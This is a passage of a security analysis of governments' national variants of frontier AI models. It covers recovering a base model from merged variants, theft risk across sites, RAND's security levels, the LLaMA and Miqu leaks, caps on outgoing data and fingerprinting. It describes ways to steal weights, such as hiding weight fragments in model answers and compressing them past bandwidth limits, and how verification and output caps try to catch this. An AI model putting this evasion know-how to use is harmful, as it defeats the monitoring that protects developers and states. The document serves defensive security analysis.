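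Another approach is to disguise each variant. *Disrupting Model Merging* (2025) reorders and rescales a model's internal components in ways that cancel out, so the model gives the same answers but its weights no longer line up with those of related models. Subtracting one variant from another would then no longer give a low-rank difference. The technique was meant to stop people merging models, and *Model Unmerging* (2025) points out that anyone with the original model can undo the reordering by searching for the closest match. A thief trying to recover the base doesn't have the original, but might be able to use one national variant in its place because the variants are so similar.

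Weight-disguising schemes that have no security proof have a poor record. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) describes an attack on one scheme for publishing altered weights. The attack recovered nearly all the original values in the layers tested, to within 1 per cent, for at most $0.22 of computing. Withholding readable merged variants is a more reliable protection.

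### What a thief gains from the base

For most purposes, a thief who has one merged variant gains little from recovering the base, because the variant already has nearly all of the base's capability. In the Mistral experiments, fine-tuning changed only the matrices that relate tokens to each other, which hold less than a fifth of the weights. The other weights were identical to the base's in every variant, so a thief with any variant would already have them.

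Recovering the base model is more useful to a thief when national tuning has damaged the variants. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on a new language. When the training text included some English, the model kept over 94 per cent of its original performance on one benchmark. Without English, it lost a great deal of what it had learned and regained only part of it. A thief with a badly tuned variant, like the first Armenian model, would therefore get a noticeably better model by recovering the base, but a thief with enough variants to do that could instead use the best of them.

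Whether the recovered base model keeps its safety training depends on when the developer did that training. Horwitz and colleagues warn that recovery could produce an unsafe model, because in their Mistral experiments the training that made the model more helpful and safe was part of the low-rank change that recovery undoes. At the time, they knew of no family of foundation models built that way. A developer that makes national variants from a finished assistant has already done most of its safety training, so every variant shares that training and the recovered base keeps it. If national tuning has weakened the refusals, recovery would restore them. A thief who wants to remove the refusals can fine-tune a single stolen variant, which is much easier than stealing several.

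The countries whose variants were stolen may have more to lose than the developer if a thief recovers the base. The thief can then subtract the base from each variant and see exactly what each government changed. *PHLoRA* (2025) turns such a difference into a working adapter without any training data. The thief can also use the base to look for tuning data. If a variant gives a particular court file a much higher probability than the base does, the file was probably in that data. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers some support for this. It tuned a small Gemma model, then trained it back until it behaved like the original, and the model still gave the earlier tuning texts a higher probability than the base did. Training a variant back to its old behaviour would therefore not give a thief as clean a comparison as recovering the base.

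### Countries that hold only adapters

Suppose five countries each hold a merged variant. A thief who can read all five may be able to work out the base. If the countries hold only adapters and the base stays on the developer's machines, stealing all five adapters doesn't help, because the files contain $M_1$ to $M_5$ but none of $W$.

Adapters do reveal the width of the base model's matrices, because their dimensions have to match. OpenAI and Google made that detail harder to extract in 2024. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) shows that the adapters of image generators can also reveal how much data they were trained on.

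The adapters become more useful to a thief once one merged variant leaks. *Enemray* (2026) trained a low-rank update for Hassaniya, an Arabic variety, on a raw base model and then added it to the instruction-tuned version of that model. A thief could similarly add one country's stolen adapter to another country's merged variant and would probably get a working mixture of the two. If the thief also recovered the base model, they could run the first country's variant exactly. A country that keeps only an adapter therefore still depends on how well other countries guard their merged variants.

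This advantage also disappears if a country runs its adapter in its own data centre, next to a copy of the base model, because a thief who can read that machine can copy the base directly instead of having to recover it.

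## Whether variants multiply the copies to protect

A thief who can copy one merged variant has no need to work out the base model from several. The simpler worry about national variants is that they give thieves more places to try. As an argument, it runs:

1. Every national variant contains nearly all of the base model's capability.
2. The developer stores every variant as a separate full copy.
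3. These copies sit in different places, with different people defending them.
4. A thief needs to succeed only once.
5. So every new variant makes it more likely that someone steals the model.

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for a report on protecting model weights and listed 38 ways to steal them. One is to find an additional, less secure copy, which can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. In one of RAND's examples from outside AI, someone stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had records on 17.5 million people. In another, attackers got Uber's user data from backups in a less protected environment.

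The claim about capability is right for merged variants, but not for adapters alone or for distilled models. The claim that one theft is enough is also right. The argument is weak where it assumes that tuning a model for a country means making a new full copy and putting it somewhere new, because a developer can do either without the other.

### Counting full copies

The number of full copies depends on how many sites there are, how many model versions each one keeps, how many merged variants it has of each version, and how many backups it makes:

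$$F = \sum_{\text{sites}}\ \sum_{\text{versions}} (b + m)(1 + k)$$

For each version at each site, $b$ is 1 if the site keeps the base model and 0 if it doesn't, $m$ is the number of merged variants, and $k$ is the number of backups of each file. Adapters add nothing to $F$. The formula also excludes the number of processors that have loaded the same weights, because that number changes with traffic.

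If a data centre serves both the global model and a merged government version, it holds two full copies, or 2 TB in the trillion-weight example. If the government version is an adapter, the data centre holds one full copy and a file of about 4 GB. Backing up everything once brings the total to four full copies in the merged case and two in the adapter case.

Even the merged version adds little risk of theft in a data centre that already holds the global model, because someone who broke in could take the global model anyway. This may be the case in the UAE, where OpenAI already runs GPT-5.6. A tuned government version on the same machines would not give the developer a new site to defend, but one on a separate classified network would.

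Suppose a developer has two model versions in service and makes a variant of each version for each of ten countries. It keeps both base models at its own site, and nobody makes backups.

| Arrangement | Full copies | Places with a full copy |
|---|---|---|
| Developer hosts everything, using adapters | 2, plus 20 adapters | 1 |
| Developer hosts everything, using merged variants | 22 | 1 |
| Each country hosts the bases and its adapters | 22, plus 20 adapters | 11 |
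| Each country hosts its merged variants | 22 | 11 |
| Each country hosts its merged variants and the global models | 42 | 11 |
| Each country hosts the global models, with no tuning | 22 | 11 |

The number of places that need guards depends on where the models are hosted. If ten countries host the ordinary global models, there are exactly as many full copies, in as many places, as if they hosted merged variants. Tuning alone adds full copies only when the developer merges the tuned changes into the model's weights, and those extra copies can all stay in one building.

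A developer that refused to make variants would still face most of the demand for local hosting, because governments ask for local hosting even of untuned models, to keep officials' questions in the country. A defender of the original argument could plausibly reply that a variant may be the reason a national site exists, since a government that has trained a model on its own court files will probably want that model at home.

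One backup of each file, stored elsewhere, would turn 22 full copies into 44 and could double the number of places that hold them. Backups are also easy to lose track of. RAND warns about files left over from training and copies that a researcher meant to keep only briefly. The developer's own site may also hold weights in several places, since some developers' staff still keep them on research machines and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

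### From places to risk

Let $p$ be the chance that someone steals the weights from one place in a year. The place gets through the year safely with probability $1-p$. If $n$ places are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Nobody has published a measured value of $p$, so the figures below are only illustrations.

| Places | Assumed risk in a year | Chance of at least one theft |
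|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 11 | 1% each | 10.5% |
| 11 | 1% at ten, 5% at one | 14.1% |
| 11 | 1% at the developer's site, 5% at ten national sites | 40.7% |

Here $n$ is the number of separately defended places, not the number of files. A developer that merges twenty variants and keeps them all at its own site still has one place to defend and a risk of about 1 per cent. More deployments mean more staff with access and more backups, so the extra files might raise $p$ a little, but they wouldn't raise it twentyfold.

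In the third row, the one weak site adds 3.6 percentage points to the total risk. Bringing it up to the standard of the others would reduce the risk about as much as closing four of the good sites. So a developer that has agreed to host in ten countries should look first at the worst-defended site. A site with a 5 per cent risk can be hard to recognise, though, because undetected thefts leave its record looking the same as if there had been none.

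### When one flaw opens every site

The eleven places probably aren't independent. They may run the same software on the same chips, and the same developer's staff may administer them. Suppose each place's risk has two parts: a chance $c$ that someone finds a flaw that opens all of them, and a chance $q$ of a failure particular to that place. Then

$$P = 1-(1-c)(1-q)^n$$

If $c$ and $q$ are both 0.5 per cent, the total risk is just under 1 per cent for one place, as before, but 5.8 per cent for eleven, instead of 10.5 per cent. If all the risk comes from shared flaws, a theft is no more likely with eleven places than with one.

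Shared flaws therefore weaken the argument that national variants multiply the copies to protect. But they also make each theft worse, because the same break-in method would expose every country's tuning data at once.

The calculation also assumes that adding sites leaves $c$ unchanged, which is doubtful for sealed servers. If ten governments each have a sealed server in their own building, ten intelligence services can study the same design for as long as they like, and a method that works on one server may work on the rest. The TEE.fail attack targeted widely used processors because a weakness in a chip is present wherever that chip is used.

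Buying from different suppliers reduces the risk of theft when a thief has to defeat both suppliers' devices, but not when defeating either is enough. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, on network links between facilities. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.01 per cent. Giving two national sites different suppliers raises the risk, because the thief can choose either site, and the chance that at least one fails is 1.99 per cent. It still limits how much one flaw can expose, which may matter more to the countries than to the developer.

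### Two leaks from recipients

The best evidence that extra holders are a real danger comes from two leaks in which nobody had to break into the developer's systems.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its language model, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later a download link appeared on the forum 4chan, presumably posted by someone who had received the weights legitimately. The model spread quickly and Meta could not get it back. By 2024 RAND had counted at least one permanent leak of a leading model, and perhaps a second, citing reports on LLaMA and a model from Mistral.

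The Mistral leak of January 2024 is closer to the situation of a national variant. Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told VentureBeat that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of one of those customers leaked a compressed version. The file spread through 4chan under the name Miqu.

In both cases the recipients could read the weights. The leaks are therefore strong evidence about licensed weights, which are protected mostly by contract, but much weaker evidence about weights on a sealed server or in a foreign data centre that the developer runs itself. The leaks also can't be used to calculate $p$, because the number of recipients who kept their copies safe is unknown. Any count of leaks would also miss thefts by spies, who have no reason to publish the weights.

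A more recent case shows how the number of recipient organisations can understate the number of people with access. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that someone had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access and that he thought a leak was nearly inevitable. The report concerned use of the model, not its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off any intruders. For a national variant whose weights a ministry can read, the relevant number is likewise the number of people who can reach the file, including contractors and backup administrators.

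### RAND's security levels and what followed

RAND's 2024 report gave the field a common scale, from SL1 to SL5, based on the attackers that a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical rule for stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights and log access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Keep weights on servers, never laptops, and track every copy |
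| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Keep weights in a few centrally managed places |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolate the machines and limit outgoing data in hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Use a completely isolated network or tamperproof devices |

RAND's advice strictly limits copies but doesn't ban them. Under SL3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy in advance, and no more than 20 people should be able to make copies. RAND says centralising copies is a precondition for many other protections, since a security team can't monitor a file it doesn't know about. It also considers models that run on a customer's premises, and allows several protected sites even at SL4.

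The harder condition for a national variant to meet is the limit on who may access the weights. SL4 never allows third parties access, so a developer can't give a ministry readable weights under licence. For SL5, RAND expected every working deployment, including those on customers' premises, to use a tamperproof device that can run and fine-tune a model but can't output its weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. It also warned that weights are significantly harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services have a history of operating against organisations within its borders. A developer that opens a site abroad may be moving its weights into such a country.

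Developers have since adopted parts of this. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 standard, which it said involved over 100 security controls. These included preliminary limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. Anthropic aimed the controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. That is a sensible first target, but the foreign state is the most important attacker to defend against when the server is in a foreign ministry.

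The most demanding proposal so far is the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, from March 2026. Their task force includes security staff from frontier laboratories and wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Under the draft, developers would keep weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks each inside a single building. A developer may have several enclaves but may not link them directly by network, and must use encrypted physical media for large transfers between them. The buildings would follow parts of the American standard for rooms that hold secret intelligence, and staff would need the highest of five levels of vetting to enter unescorted.

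Under rules like these, ten national sites would need ten such buildings and ten vetted teams. That would probably limit the number of sites more effectively than any general advice to limit copies. But the draft is voluntary, as are the AI security guidelines that NIST, the American standards agency, has been preparing since 2025.

Weights are also one of the few AI secrets that a developer can centralise. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design knowledge behind a model, which are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and which an employee can give away in a short conversation. A developer that keeps copies of its weights in many places gives up the advantage of being able to centralise them.

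### Old variants left running

New base models appear faster than governments can adopt them, and someone must keep the old base running until a country has tuned and tested its variant on the new one. If a developer released a base every six months and each country used its variants for two years, four versions would be in use at once. The ten-country example would grow from 22 full copies to 44 if the countries host their own.

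The number of places would still be eleven, so the risk calculation would barely change. Old variants are dangerous mainly because people stop paying attention to them. The engineer who installed the server moves to another job, or the ministry buys a replacement and leaves the old machine in a cupboard. An isolated server may also have had no security fixes since it started running.

One reply is that old models aren't worth stealing. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that if a thief needs months or years to get the weights out, the model may no longer be valuable by the end. The risk calculation can account for this by multiplying each site's risk of theft by what a thief would gain there. A site with a 5 per cent risk and a model worth a fifth as much as the newest one adds the same expected loss as a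 site with a 1 per cent risk and the newest model.

The reply is convincing for a commercial rival, which wants the best model on the market. But a leaked model can be old and still strong. Mensch called the leaked Mistral model old, yet The Decoder reported that in early tests it mostly matched or beat Mixtral, the company's strongest open model. A model also keeps its dangerous abilities after a better one comes out. If it can find flaws in a power company's software, it can still find them two years later, unless the company has fixed them. The argument that a stolen model loses value is strongest once an openly published model has the same abilities, because a thief could then download that one instead.

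The state's own data stays sensitive as a variant ages. If a variant has memorised a patient's psychiatric history, that history is as private in 2030 as it was when the ministry supplied it. The contract's deletion clause should therefore set a date for each version, and someone should check that the custodian has deleted it by then.

### Limits on outgoing data

Frontier weights are large, which helps defenders. A hacker who controls a server still has to send the file out, and the developer can limit how much data leaves the building. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over its network.

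For SL4, RAND suggests a yearly limit on outgoing data of perhaps 5 per cent of the size of the weights, enforced by hardware so that a hacker can't turn it off. For a 1 TB model, this is 50 GB a year, so sending out the whole file would take 20 years. That estimate is too optimistic, because a thief may accept a compressed or partial model. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller, which reduces the 20 years to two at most. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could compress weights considerably more than developers do for everyday use.

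A busy national service would have trouble staying under the limit. If civil servants asked 2 million questions a day and the average answer took up 2 kilobytes, the answers would come to 4 GB a day, or about 1.5 TB a year, roughly thirty times the 5 per cent limit. Compressing the answers before they leave would help, since text generally compresses better than weights do. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to accommodate, and others thought them ineffective and harmful to ordinary users.

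Rinberg and colleagues take a different approach, which is to check whether the answers are genuine. A hacker who controls the server can hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, but this changes the words that the model would otherwise have produced. A separate trusted machine runs the model again with the same random choices and looks for differences. Small differences also arise innocently, so some hidden data can still get through. On an open model with 30 billion weights, the method reduced the hidden share to under 0.5 per cent of the traffic. For a 1 TB model whose servers send out about that much data daily, the time needed for a theft rises from about one day to more than 200. (The checking machine has to run the model too, so this defence adds a copy of the weights.)

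Having many sites weakens limits on outgoing data. If eleven sites hold the same base model and each may send out data equal to 5 per cent of the model's size a year, a thief inside all of them could collect up to 55 per cent of the model in that time. The developer therefore needs a limit on the total across all sites, which is difficult to enforce when different companies and ministries run them.

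The limits also don't stop anyone from carrying out a drive. Brown and colleagues explicitly leave out insiders with physical access, who are the people a developer should worry about most in a ministry's own building.

The limits also fail to protect adapters. Under the 50 GB yearly limit, the 3.9 GB adapter from the trillion-weight example could leave in about four weeks. A small distilled model of 10 GB could leave in under eleven weeks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limits depend on a model being much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and they call for other controls where it isn't.

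This matters little to the developer but could be serious for the state, since the state's tuning data would have left traces in the adapter. Strong protection for the developer's weights doesn't guarantee that a government's adapter in the same building is safe. The adapter needs its own encryption key and a short list of people who may use it.

Because adapters are small, once a national site has a base, the developer can update the variant by sending a file that fits under the usual limit. Under the SL5 draft, a new merged variant would have to travel on a physical drive, creating another copy that could be lost.

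### Marks that trace a leaked copy

If a developer gives ten countries one copy each, it can mark each copy differently. The marks don't prevent theft, but the developer could use them to identify which site a leaked copy came from.

Brown and colleagues tested a mark hidden in the weights. They encoded 128 bits recording the time and place of origin, added error correction, and spread the result as tiny changes over randomly chosen weights in one layer. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second. After further tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 per cent of the raw bits were wrong, and the error correction recovered the full record. The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly mild, since the tuning in the Armenian experiment used 10 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues didn't test the mark against someone trying to remove it.

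The developer can read that mark only with the leaked file. If the thief only offers the stolen model as a service, the developer needs a mark that shows up in the model's answers. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train a model to give particular answers to secret questions. The answers are sensible but unusual, so other models rarely give them. The developer can train each recipient's copy on different questions and later ask a suspicious service those questions.

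To avoid accusing an innocent party, the developer has to know how often an unrelated model would match by luck. If it chose each secret answer at random from $k$ candidates and asks $M$ questions, the chance that an unrelated model gives more than $m$ matching answers is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2}{M}\left(m-\frac{M}{k}\right)^2\right)$$

With three candidates and 30 questions, the chance of more than 25 matches is below one in 3 million.

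A developer needs many secret questions, because asking one may reveal it, and the thief can then block it. Nasery and colleagues fitted 24,576 such questions into a Llama model with 8 billion weights without making it noticeably worse, and the questions still worked after ordinary tuning. Having many questions also helps against recipients who pool their copies and look for the differences. *EverTracer* (2025), which describes another way to mark models, notes that researchers had not yet systematically studied deliberate attempts to erase such marks.

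National variants complicate the marking slightly. If countries run adapters on a shared base model, each site's copy of the base needs its own mark, or a leaked copy couldn't be traced to a site. A merged variant already carries some evidence of its origin. For example, unusually detailed knowledge of Emirati permit rules suggests that a model came from the United Arab Emirates. That evidence points to the country but not to the ministry, contractor or backup from which the model leaked.

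Marks should deter someone like the employee who leaked Mistral's model more than they deter a spy, though Mensch said that model was watermarked and the employee leaked it anyway. If an intelligence service steals a variant and runs it only on its own network, the developer has no file to examine and no service to query.
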